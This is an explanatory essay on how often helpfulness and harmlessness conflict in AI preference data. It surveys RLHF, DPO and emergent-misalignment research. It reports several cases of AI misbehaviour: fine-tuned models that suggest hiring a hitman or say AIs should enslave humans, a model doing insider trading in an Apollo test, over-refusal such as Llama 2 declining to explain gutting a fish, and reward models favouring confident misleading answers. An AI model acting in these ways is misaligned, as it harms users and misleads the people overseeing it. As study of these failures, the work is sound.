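# Do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in AI preference data, and how often?

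## How preference data are made and what counts as a value conflict in them

The companies behind chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude start with a network trained to continue text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Much of that later training uses preference comparisons. A comparison, or pair, consists of a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label recording which answer is better by some criterion. Two common criteria are helpfulness, which is how well an answer does what the user asked for, and harmlessness, which is how well it avoids causing or assisting harm. In each dataset, these words mean whatever its labellers took them to mean.

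Often the same answer is both more helpful and more harmless. But a flat refusal can be safe without being any help, and a thorough answer to a would-be burglar is helpful but unsafe. How often the two criteria favor different answers bears on an argument for optimism about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The argument holds that good traits mostly agree in the training data, so a model can learn "be good" as one simple target. That requires comparisons in which the traits agree to far outnumber those in which they conflict. Whether they do depends partly on how people collect comparisons and how they define a conflict.

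### Collecting a comparison

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave an early, detailed account of the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model. At each turn, they typed a message, read two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In one version of the task, workers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to get the model to say something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, so the reply they rejected was treated as the better one in training. The core dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

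The team gave workers little guidance on what "helpful" or "harmful" meant and mostly relied on their intuitions. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. The team discarded near-ties, the pairs with the weakest preference, and gave all the others equal weight regardless of how strong the preference was.

Other teams use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or an eight-point scale without one. Training normally reduces the answer to a binary choice, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Some teams instead have each answer rated separately, then pair a high-rated one with a lower-rated one. The labeller may also be another language model. Human data is expensive (Lambert puts a small contract at around $500,000), and many teams new to the method do without it. Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI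 labels goes into the latest models.

Lambert adds that the "chosen" answer is only better than the one it was compared with. Both answers may be wrong, or both harmful, and the pair can still have a usable label.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A label on one pair of answers doesn't tell a model how to handle a new prompt. The usual fix is a reward model: a second network, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, which gives any answer a score. Write s(A) for the score of answer A. The Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices by assuming that

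P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50% chance either way, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log P(labelled winner preferred). If the reward model puts the labelled winner 3 points ahead, the loss is about 0.05. If it puts the winner 3 points behind, the loss is about 3.05, and training makes a larger correction.

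The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the result, so comparisons alone can't show whether either answer was good.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the chat model towards higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on an algebraic identity: under the RLHF objective with its drift penalty, the best possible chat model already encodes the reward that produced it. Up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, the score of answer A equals

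β · log( π(A) / π_ref(A) ),

where π(A) is the probability that the model in training gives to A, π_ref(A) is the probability under the frozen starting model, and β sets how tightly the two stay together. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting these implicit scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss on the chat model itself. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the push is strongest where the model currently has the order wrong.

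Both routes take in exactly the same triples of prompt, winner and loser. If the labels contradict one another, neither route offers an escape.

### Agreement pairs and conflict pairs

Suppose someone asks how to get a wine stain out of a cotton shirt. One answer says to blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and work in some detergent. The other is vague about the stain and recommends soaking the shirt in a mixture of bleach and ammonia cleaner, which gives off toxic gas. The first answer is both more helpful and less harmful. A pair like this, in which the same answer is better on every trait being compared, is called an agreement pair.

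Suppose someone asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account. One answer gives a workable method step by step. The other declines, mentions that this is illegal, and suggests a lawyer if there is a real dispute over the contents. These answers form a conflict pair because a labeller who judges only how well each one does what the user asked will pick the first, while a labeller who judges only harm will pick the second.

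However, the same dangerous question can produce a pair with a conflict or one without, depending on which two answers the labeller sees. If the polite refusal is paired with a refusal that insults the user, the polite one is probably both more helpful and less harmful.

Finding conflict pairs requires dual-label data, in which each pair of answers has a separate label for each trait. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected such data at Peking University for *Safe RLHF*. Annotators first marked each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the two answers for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. The answer that complies ranks higher for helpfulness, and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The safety marks also show that some pairs contain two safe answers or two unsafe ones, which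 can't be determined from the rankings alone. If the two rankings disagree on a pair of safe answers, it is still a conflict pair by the definition, but much less is at stake.

The conflict rate is the share of pairs in which the labels for two traits favour different answers, counting only pairs labelled on both traits and excluding ties. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) uses this definition and takes the idea of a preference conflict from *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

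Li and colleagues also point out that if a developer adds up a DPO loss for each trait, the two losses pull in opposite directions on a conflict pair. They write the losses as exact negatives of each other, which isn't quite right, because only the directions of the push are opposite. As a result, with weight w on the helpfulness label and 1 − w on the harmlessness label, the total loss on that pair is smallest when the model's implied probability of preferring the more helpful answer is exactly w. At equal weights the two answers end up level, and at w = 0.8 the more helpful one ends up ahead by log 4, or about 1.4 points. A conflict pair can therefore teach the model how much of one trait to give up for the other, but not that the two go together.

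### Three other things called conflict

Two datasets can reward opposite behaviour even if no single pair in either one contains a conflict. The preferred response tends to engage with the request in Anthropic's helpfulness data and to decline it in the red-teaming data. Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other. But the prompts in the two sets differ, so a model that can tell a dangerous request from an ordinary one can fit both, and models trained on the mixture largely did.

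Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets where several people had labelled each pair. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Very little of this disagreement seems to be about helpfulness versus harmlessness. When the researchers sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, length played a part in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while a choice between complying and refusing played a part in only 5% and 4%. People who care only about helpfulness can still disagree about how long an answer should be, and annotators can all agree on a pair where the two values conflict if they all put safety first.

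Some developers train models to follow an explicit list of principles, which can conflict with each other. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) examined how such principles apply to existing pairs of answers. They sort pairs into consensus (at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other), conflict (at least two principles favour different answers) and indifference (no principle favours either). In one example of conflict, which involves nothing dangerous, "Take an aspirin" does better on being helpful and "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge pairs on each of 21 principles separately, and found conflict in 15–20% of pairs across two safety datasets.

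That figure is not a straightforward conflict rate. A pair counts as a conflict if just two of the 21 principles disagree, which raises the figure, but indifferent pairs stay in the denominator, which lowers it. A pair can count as consensus when one principle favours an answer and the other twenty are indifferent. GPT-4o made these judgements, and human annotators often disagreed with them. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, people chose the answer that the consensus opposed 28.9% of the time. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes the same cases as annotators misreading or ignoring the text of the principles. GPT-4o may instead have misjudged some of them, and Buyl and colleagues concede that even a single principle such as "reject cruelty" takes discretion to apply.

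Which of these a researcher can observe depends on the data:

| Kind of data | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per pair, one annotator | Which answer won | Which trait decided it, and whether another trait pointed the other way |
| Two datasets, each with its own criterion | Opposite behaviour winning in each | How often the traits split within a pair |
| Dual-label data | Traits splitting within a pair | Whether other annotators would give the same labels |
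| Several annotators per pair, one verdict each | Disagreement between people | Whether they differ over values, taste or facts |
| Pairs judged against written principles | Colliding principles | Whether people would judge the principles the same way |

### What a single label hides

Most of the argument about helpfulness and harmlessness concerns splits within a pair, which single-label data can't show. If the dataset records only that the refusal won in the email example, the entry looks exactly like one in which the refusal was better in every respect. Anthropic's original data has this limitation even though it covers both traits, because each pair was labeled for only one of them.

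Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of hidden context, meaning information that affected the label but never reaches the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the criterion they were using. They prove that, given unlimited data and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss combines the hidden criteria by ranking answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives.

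Borda count can give odd results. Suppose a risky question has three possible answers: full instructions, safe general advice, and a refusal. People judging helpfulness rank them in that order, and people judging harmlessness rank them in reverse. If 60% of the labels are for helpfulness, the full instructions win 60% of their comparisons with each other answer and come first. If 60% are for harmlessness, the refusal comes first. The safe general advice never wins outright at any mix, although many people would call it the best of the three. Borda count also ignores the amount of harm, because it counts how often an answer wins and not by how much. Whoever decides how many labels of each kind to collect in effect sets the trade-off weight, possibly without meaning to.

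The dataset behind *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) has a single overall preference as well as separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which allows a partial check of which trait the overall preference followed. Buyl and colleagues compared how each kind of label ranked their principles. The overall preferences ordered 25.6% of principle pairs differently from the helpfulness labels and 32.1% differently from the harmlessness labels. Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so this is at most weak evidence that the overall preferences followed helpfulness more closely.

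### Reading a conflict rate

To judge whether a conflict rate of 20% is high, we can compare it with the rate for two unrelated labels. If each label is equally likely to favour either answer, they disagree half the time by chance. A rate of 50% therefore means the traits are unrelated, which would already weaken the optimistic argument. Only a rate above 50% means that doing better on one trait tends to go with doing worse on the other.

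Between those landmarks a simple model helps. For each pair, let X be the difference between the two answers in helpfulness and Y the difference in harmlessness, and suppose that X and Y are jointly normal with correlation r. Both have mean zero, because which answer comes first is arbitrary. The labels record only the signs of X and Y, and a conflict is a pair in which the signs differ. Then

conflict rate = arccos(r) / π.

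After rescaling, we can treat X and Y as the projections of a random point in the plane onto two axes separated by an angle of arccos(r). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X and Y have opposite signs when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges cover 2·arccos(r) of the full 2π, so the probability of opposite signs is arccos(r)/π.

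Solving the formula for the correlation gives r = cos(π × conflict rate). Tsoi and Dönmez report a conflict rate of 19.2% between helpfulness and truthfulness in UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, which implies a correlation of about 0.82. Li and colleagues report a rate of 53.8% between helpfulness and harmlessness in BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, which implies a correlation of about −0.12. So helpfulness and truthfulness are closely correlated even though they conflict in nearly one response pair in five, while helpfulness and harmlessness are almost unrelated, with a slight tendency towards opposition. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they involve different traits, labellers and prompts. Under this formula, even a correlation of 0.5, which many social scientists would call strong, means that a third of response pairs conflict, and reducing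 that to a tenth requires a correlation of about 0.95.

The conflict rate depends on which direction of a trait counts as good. Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness conflicts with length in 22.6% of pairs in the HelpSteer dataset if longer answers count as better, and in 77.4% of the same pairs if shorter answers do. The rate also depends on the number of traits. At least two of three unrelated labels will disagree 75% of the time, and the baseline for k labels is 1 − 2^(1−k), so a rate for five traits isn't comparable with a rate for two.

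Independent errors in the helpfulness and harmlessness labels push the measured conflict rate towards 50%, whatever the true relationship between the two. Dropping ties and near-ties tends to move the rate away from 50%, because weakly related labels are closest to random when the responses are hard to separate.

The most worrying assumption is that one correlation describes the whole dataset. If a fifth of the prompts are dangerous requests with a conflict rate of 75%, and the rest are everyday requests with a rate of 5%, the overall rate is 19%. The formula then gives a correlation of about 0.83, even though the correlation is about 0.99 for the everyday requests and about −0.71 for the dangerous ones.

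## The view that good traits mostly agree in training data

Optimists can accept that dangerous requests produce many conflict pairs. Much of what people ask a chat model isn't dangerous, and when someone wants a formula for a spreadsheet, the answer that works best is usually honest and harmless too. As a list of premises, their argument is:

1. In most preference comparisons, one answer is better all round.
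2. A single feature, roughly "this is a good answer", therefore predicts most of the labels.
3. Training tends to find simple features like this one, which account for many examples at once.
4. A model trained on such data therefore comes to aim at goodness in general, including in situations the data never covered.

People who hold this view have defended premises 3 and 4 in print, but none seems to state premise 1 outright. They argue from theory or from how trained models behave, and they don't count comparisons.

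### Where the premises come from

The claim closest to premise 1 is about text in general. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) collects reactions to an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave much more widely. In one, Ben Hoffman pointed out that people use the same words of approval for good code and good conduct, which may lead a network that learns to imitate text to group the two. Maxwell Tabarrok inferred that good and bad behaviours are highly correlated in general. Gavin Leech, reviewing AI in 2025, called the correlation of bad things in current models the great safety discovery of the year, and on net good news. These remarks concern either the text a model first learns from or its final behaviour, and none are about the preference comparisons that come in between.

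Premise 2 follows from premise 1, but it would be true of almost any dataset. Suppose each pair has a helpfulness label and a harmlessness label, and a fraction c of the pairs are conflict pairs. A single feature picks one winner per pair. On an agreement pair it can match both labels, and on a conflict pair it matches exactly one of the two. The best it can do is therefore to match

(1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2

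of the labels. With a conflict rate of 5%, that is 97.5%. At the 53.8% that Li, Zhang and colleagues found in BeaverTails, it is still 73%. The conflict rate matters more for what a model stands to gain from learning the traits separately, which is at most c/2 of the labels: 2.5% in one case and 27% in the other. Premise 3 is much more plausible when that gain is small.

A version of premise 3 appears in John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on whether ordinary deep learning might produce aligned AI without special techniques. Wentworth noted that networks trained only to predict their data often represent something like a tree in a simple way, sometimes with a single neuron. He gave a 70% chance that such networks would represent human values in a similarly simple way. A network later trained on human feedback could then score well just by reusing that representation.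 He gave this second step a 10–20% chance, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term.

The second step is so uncertain because the feedback has to be good enough to point to human values, but too noisy for the network to work out how people produced the labels. A network that could do so would score even better by modelling the labellers. Wentworth wasn't sure any data would meet both conditions.

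### Garriga-Alonso's essay

Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, is much more confident, though he says he isn't fully convinced. He argues that models learn what is good and bad during pretraining, the initial training on text, and that later training quickly pushes them into what he calls "the good attractor". His evidence is that models have stayed nice as developers trained them harder, that they are hard to make evil by prompting alone, and that their written reasoning has never shown them scheming to take over the world.

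Garriga-Alonso attributes many of the remaining failures to confusion over how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. His main example is a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI systems. A model plays a stock trader and gets a tip about an unannounced merger. One colleague mentions the risk of insider trading, another says that everyone is counting on the model, and it buys the shares. Garriga-Alonso compares the model to a subordinate trying to please a manager who wants deniability. When Apollo's researchers added instructions that strongly discouraged the behaviour, the rate went to nearly 0%, and when the instructions strongly encouraged it, the rate went to nearly 100%. He concludes that the model was trying its best to balance the two values and did so correctly once someone specified the trade-off. He thinks jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give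 answers it would normally refuse) also work by confusing the model about the trade-off, not by turning it evil.

The drop to nearly 0% fits this reading well. The rise to nearly 100% fits less well, because a model with good values should sometimes refuse when clearly pushed to break the law. The test is at least as good a demonstration of obedience as of good values. This is less of a problem for Garriga-Alonso's thesis, that models follow their developers' intentions, than for premise 4, which is about goodness in general. He also expects jailbreaks to go away as models become more capable, but admits that the evidence from the research group FAR AI is "basically a wash", because without explicit safety training, larger models weren't consistently harder to jailbreak.

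His explanation that models are confused about the trade-off also assumes that conflicts occur. The optimistic argument holds only if they are rare or easy to settle by instruction. The essay offers some evidence that instructions can settle them, but none about how rare they are.

### Emergent misalignment

Much of the recent confidence in premise 3 comes from the insecure-code experiment, first released in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and later results. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated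 to code, compared with 0% for the original model. It told someone who'd had enough of her husband to consider a hitman, and it said that AIs should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

In their control experiments, models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, or models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

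Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, built cleaner examples of the effect by training small models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier models. A rank-1 adapter, which changes a network's weights along a single direction, was enough to produce the effect. In a talk, Soligo (2025) reported that the directions behind misalignment in models trained on different datasets had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the same direction re-aligned models trained on different datasets. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the bad behaviour to medicine. We'd expect these results if training tends to produce simple shared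 features.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find the shared feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Code was a ninth area. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the nine made it broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct answers didn't. On 44 test prompts, models trained on bad advice about maths, science, health or cars gave misaligned answers 56–71% of the time, compared with 20% after training on insecure code.

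The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features, to extract 2.1 million features. They shortlisted the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then turned each one up or down to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The feature with the strongest effect, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

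The evidence so far concerns bad traits, and the best evidence about good ones comes from retraining misaligned models. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had a misalignment rate of 17.7% after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the rate to 0.1%. A similar number of correct health answers lowered it to 0.5%, even though health has nothing to do with code. OpenAI's own summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), concludes that "alignment also generalizes strongly". It recommends asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

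Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, drew a similar inference. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the insecure-code result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that good things were becoming linked in "a central preference vector". If training a model toward one bad trait makes the rest of its behavior worse, training it toward a good one should make the rest better. He expected this to help only with AIs well short of superintelligence.

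The inference is reasonable, but the repair experiments support it less than they seem to. The model had been well behaved until the team fine-tuned it, so a few good examples may only have returned it to its earlier state. We can't tell from these experiments whether training a fresh model to write secure code would make it kind.

Wang and colleagues list ten features that strongly affect misalignment, several related to sarcasm. Turning up the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts in 54% of the relevant tests without making it less accurate, whereas the models trained on bad advice got facts wrong 61–92% of the time.

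The relationship between helpfulness and harmlessness depends heavily on the choice of training examples. Secure code is both more helpful and less harmful than insecure code, so the two would form an agreement pair, as would good and bad medical advice. In effect, these experiments trained models on the worse answer in agreement pairs, and the models became broadly misaligned. Complying with a harmful request is different because it beats refusal only on helpfulness. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to comply did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. These results support Garriga-Alonso's view of jailbreaks. They also make it harder to explain both traits with a single goodness feature, since a model's willingness to trade one for the other seems at least partly separate from its general goodness.

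OpenAI's results are more mixed. Turning up the toxic persona barely raised compliance with harmful requests, from 10% to 11%, but the models trained on bad advice complied 17–72% of the time.

### The reply from Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss emergent misalignment in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the title *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They accept the result as a small piece of good news, mainly because it suggests that relatively weak AIs will be more useful than they had expected. They give two reasons not to read more into it.

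One objection is that the "goodness" direction inside a model probably isn't real goodness. It may, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to uncomfortable truths. Critics cite the trouble models have with trade-offs that people find obvious, as when Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. The other objection is that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Developers can lightly tune the same network to profess virtue or vice, so the important part is the mechanism that selects the persona.

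Both objections target premise 4. Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that most comparisons agree, and their point about trade-offs actually gets stronger if they do. Suppose a model scores answers by

w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness,

where w is the trade-off weight. On an agreement pair both terms favour the same answer, so any w between 0 and 1 puts the answers in the right order. A dataset of nothing but agreement pairs would teach a model that both traits are good and very little about what to do when they split. The model could look excellent on everyday requests and still have a badly wrong w.

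The fish example is a slightly different kind of failure. Most people see no harm in explaining how to gut a fish, so for them helpfulness and harmlessness don't conflict here. Llama 2's notion of harm was too broad, and a better weighting of the two would only partly make up for that.

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) found a similar distortion when comparing language models' judgements with people's. Some models rated well-formed sentences as ungrammatical if the sentences described something immoral, and rated objects as worth less if someone had used them to cause harm. Both kinds of rating became more accurate when the researchers removed the direction that represented moral value. These models seem to have something like a shared "good", but it covers too much. This is far less serious than the disaster Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but it supports their doubt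 that the learned direction represents what is actually good.

Premise 4 was also the main point of disagreement in *Will we get alignment by default*, a debate that followed Garriga-Alonso's essay. Garriga-Alonso argued that models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 are good "to their core" and that each generation can help align the next. Simon Lermen replied that we may get only one attempt at alignment and that current methods are too weak to scale.

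### Whether linked traits reveal anything about the data

The link between good traits in a model seems to exist before any preference training, so it doesn't show that those traits went together in the model's preference data. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment on a base model, which has only been through pretraining, and it became misaligned too. Its rate of misalignment was higher than that of the chat version of the same model, although the team advise caution about the exact numbers.

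In OpenAI's study, Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, whose developers had filtered refusals out of its training data and rewarded it for answering every query. The two versions of GPT-4o had therefore learned to respond very differently when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Yet fine-tuning on wrong answers made them misaligned to a similar degree.

Work from 2026 also traces the effect to pretraining, though researchers disagree about how it works. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), four unrelated kinds of bad training data share a small set of directions that the model has before fine-tuning. Suppressing those directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues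 (2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between models. Prompts closer to the fine-tuning data in the base model's representation drew more evil answers (the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73). If they are right, premise 3 is doubtful, because what looks like one shared feature is really resemblance to the training examples. But in both accounts the spread of misalignment depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning, so we'd expect it whether the conflict rate in the preference data was 5% or 50%.

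An optimist could drop premise 1. If pretraining already supplies a notion of goodness, preference data only has to point to it, as in Wentworth's version of the argument, and a fairly high conflict rate might do no harm. But agreement pairs can't supply the trade-off weight, so it would still have to come from another source.

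## The view that helpfulness and harmlessness truly conflict in the data

The main evidence against premise 1, that one answer is usually better all round, comes from a 2022 Anthropic study by Bai and colleagues. They knew of no earlier work that explicitly studied the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, and teams at Meta and Peking University later cited them for it. Because harmlessness often constrains helpfulness, Bai and colleagues expected the two objectives to be partly anti-correlated, and they tested this on reward models.

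### Anthropic's data

The team collected comparisons in three tranches, each with replies from better models than the last:

| Tranche | Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same assistant, usually with a reward model picking the best of 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
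| Online | RLHF-trained models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Each pair is labeled for only one trait, so we can't calculate a conflict rate from these data. The two kinds of data also differ in which models wrote the replies. Almost all the red-teaming comparisons involve the earliest model, while most of the helpfulness comparisons involve better ones.

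### The mixture experiment

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures that ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness (red-teaming) data in steps of 10%. Every mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so the amount of data couldn't explain the results. They did this at several model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and tested each model on held-out comparisons of both kinds. Models trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other.

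A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to red-teaming would score at chance, getting about half the pairs right. To do much worse than that, it has to learn something that predicts the labels and then use it in the wrong direction. If it is right 30% of the time, reversing all its choices would make it right 70% of the time.

Suppose a reward model scores answers only by how far they engage with the request, and the more engaged answer wins 70% of the helpfulness pairs and 25% of the red-teaming pairs. A model trained on the helpfulness data will score more engaged answers higher, so it will get 25% of the red-teaming pairs right. A model trained on the red-teaming data will score them lower and get 30% of the helpfulness pairs right. If the two datasets rewarded unrelated features, such as clarity and politeness, a model trained on either one would score about 50% on the other.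 If overall goodness decided most labels in both, it would score above 50%.

So the experiment rules out the simplest version of the optimistic argument, in which one feature that always counts in the same direction explains most labels in both datasets. The reversal also appears on other test data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained small reward models on Anthropic's data. On one set of ordinary instructions, the models trained only on helpfulness data picked the better answer 87% of the time, and those trained only on harmlessness data did so 18% of the time.

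What the reversal implies about conflict within pairs is less clear. If we use the helpfulness-trained model's preferences in place of the missing helpfulness labels, and they differ from the harmlessness labels on most red-teaming pairs, the conflict rate on those pairs would seem to be above 50%. But the model was trained on ordinary requests, so it may be a poor guide to which replies a person judging helpfulness would choose on dangerous ones. The red-teamers also tried to get the assistant to use toxic language. The model might prefer a reply that insults the user to a bland one because the insult is more engaging, even though it is no more helpful. Using the model's preferences would then count the pair as a conflict when a person's helpfulness and harmlessness judgments would agree.

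### Larger models and other skills

Other results in the same study make the conflict look more manageable. Since the team had more helpfulness data than harmlessness data, they also tried giving the harmlessness comparisons extra weight:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss,

with λ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy across the two kinds of data was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. The mixture experiment had a similar pattern. For larger models, accuracy changed steeply near the all-helpfulness and all-harmlessness ends and hardly at all in between, so a fairly small share of the missing kind of data was enough to undo most of the reversal.

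The largest model's accuracy barely moved as λ rose from 1 to 10, so it must have been able to distinguish the two kinds of comparison most of the time. If the two datasets had contained the same pairs with opposite labels, the model's best probability of preferring the safer answer would have been the share of the total weight on the label favoring that answer. That share rises from 50% to 91% over this range, whatever the model's size.

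Training reward models on both helpfulness and harmlessness data still made them slightly under-confident. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, meaning that their scores predicted how often people would prefer each answer.

The team then checked whether other kinds of training interfere in the same way. They mixed the chat data with an existing dataset of human comparisons between summaries. Large reward models trained on the mix did as well on each dataset as models trained on that dataset alone. RLHF on chat data also improved the programming of larger models that the team had already fine-tuned on Python code. Bai and colleagues concluded that the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is "relatively unique".

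Two skills are a small sample, though, and neither is a moral trait. The same study contains a few hints that helpfulness and honesty can conflict. On a separate set of test pairs, the largest reward model was confidently wrong three times, and each time it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, it scored a detailed account of US presidential elections with several errors far above a reply in which the assistant said it didn't know and suggested a Google search. The wrong answer only appears more helpful, but crowdworkers who don't check facts would have trouble telling the difference.

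When crowdworkers judged helpfulness alone, they preferred a model trained only to be helpful to one trained to be both helpful and harmless. But when they compared each model's replies with those of professional writers, they preferred the model trained on both 56% of the time and the helpful-only model 51% of the time. The researchers suspect that this is because the writers' prompts were different, and they describe many of them as "softball questions". They write that they "do expect that this tension is real", but they attribute part of it to their own procedure, in which red-teamers chose the more harmful reply. At one stage, this procedure produced models that responded to any remotely sensitive question with exaggerated caution.

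### Classifying the request before scoring the answer

Bai and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data may first classify the request as reasonable or harmful, then score the answer by the standard for that class. If larger models are better at classifying requests, that would explain why size helps so much.

They have some evidence that larger models can tell red-teaming prompts from helpfulness prompts. In a separate experiment, they measured how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. Without seeing any harmful examples, the best detector reached an AUROC of about 0.85, meaning it had about an 85% chance of rating a random red-teaming prompt as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt. Guessing would give 0.5. With ten harmful examples, it reached 0.94. The representations therefore contain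 information that helps separate the two kinds of prompt, but the experiment doesn't show that the reward models use it.

Even if the datasets conflict, an optimist could say that the values don't. The feature that was preferred in one dataset and rejected in the other was probably something like engagement, which isn't a value. A pharmacist who fills one prescription and refuses an obviously forged one needn't have two competing values, because doing the job well requires both actions. In the same way, a model could learn a single target, the answer a good assistant would give to each request, and all the labels could be consistent with it.

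I think context can settle which response should be labeled better without removing the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Once we know that someone wants to break into an ex-partner's email account, we know that the refusal should be preferred. Working instructions would still be more helpful to that person, so this remains a conflict pair.

Classification also brings the trade-off weight back in another form. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability p that the person asking is malicious. Answering does B units of good if the person is honest and H units of harm if not. Answering is then worthwhile when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × H, or equivalently when

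p < B / (B + H).

If the possible harm is nine times the benefit, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm, p, is above 10%. Somebody has to set that ratio, which is the same as choosing a trade-off weight. A better classifier leaves fewer requests near the cutoff, which fits the finding that the tension shrinks as models grow. But a worried parent and a would-be poisoner can ask how much of a painkiller is fatal in the same words, and no classifier given only the prompt can tell them apart.

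Anthropic didn't deliberately set this cutoff in its data. Workers chose a task before typing anything, so a reward model can do well by identifying which task a prompt came from.

### How Safe RLHF handles opposed labels

Dai and colleagues had annotators label each pair of responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they built a training method, Safe RLHF, around the possibility that the two labels would disagree. Their serial-killer example pairs a safe refusal with an unsafe answer that complies.

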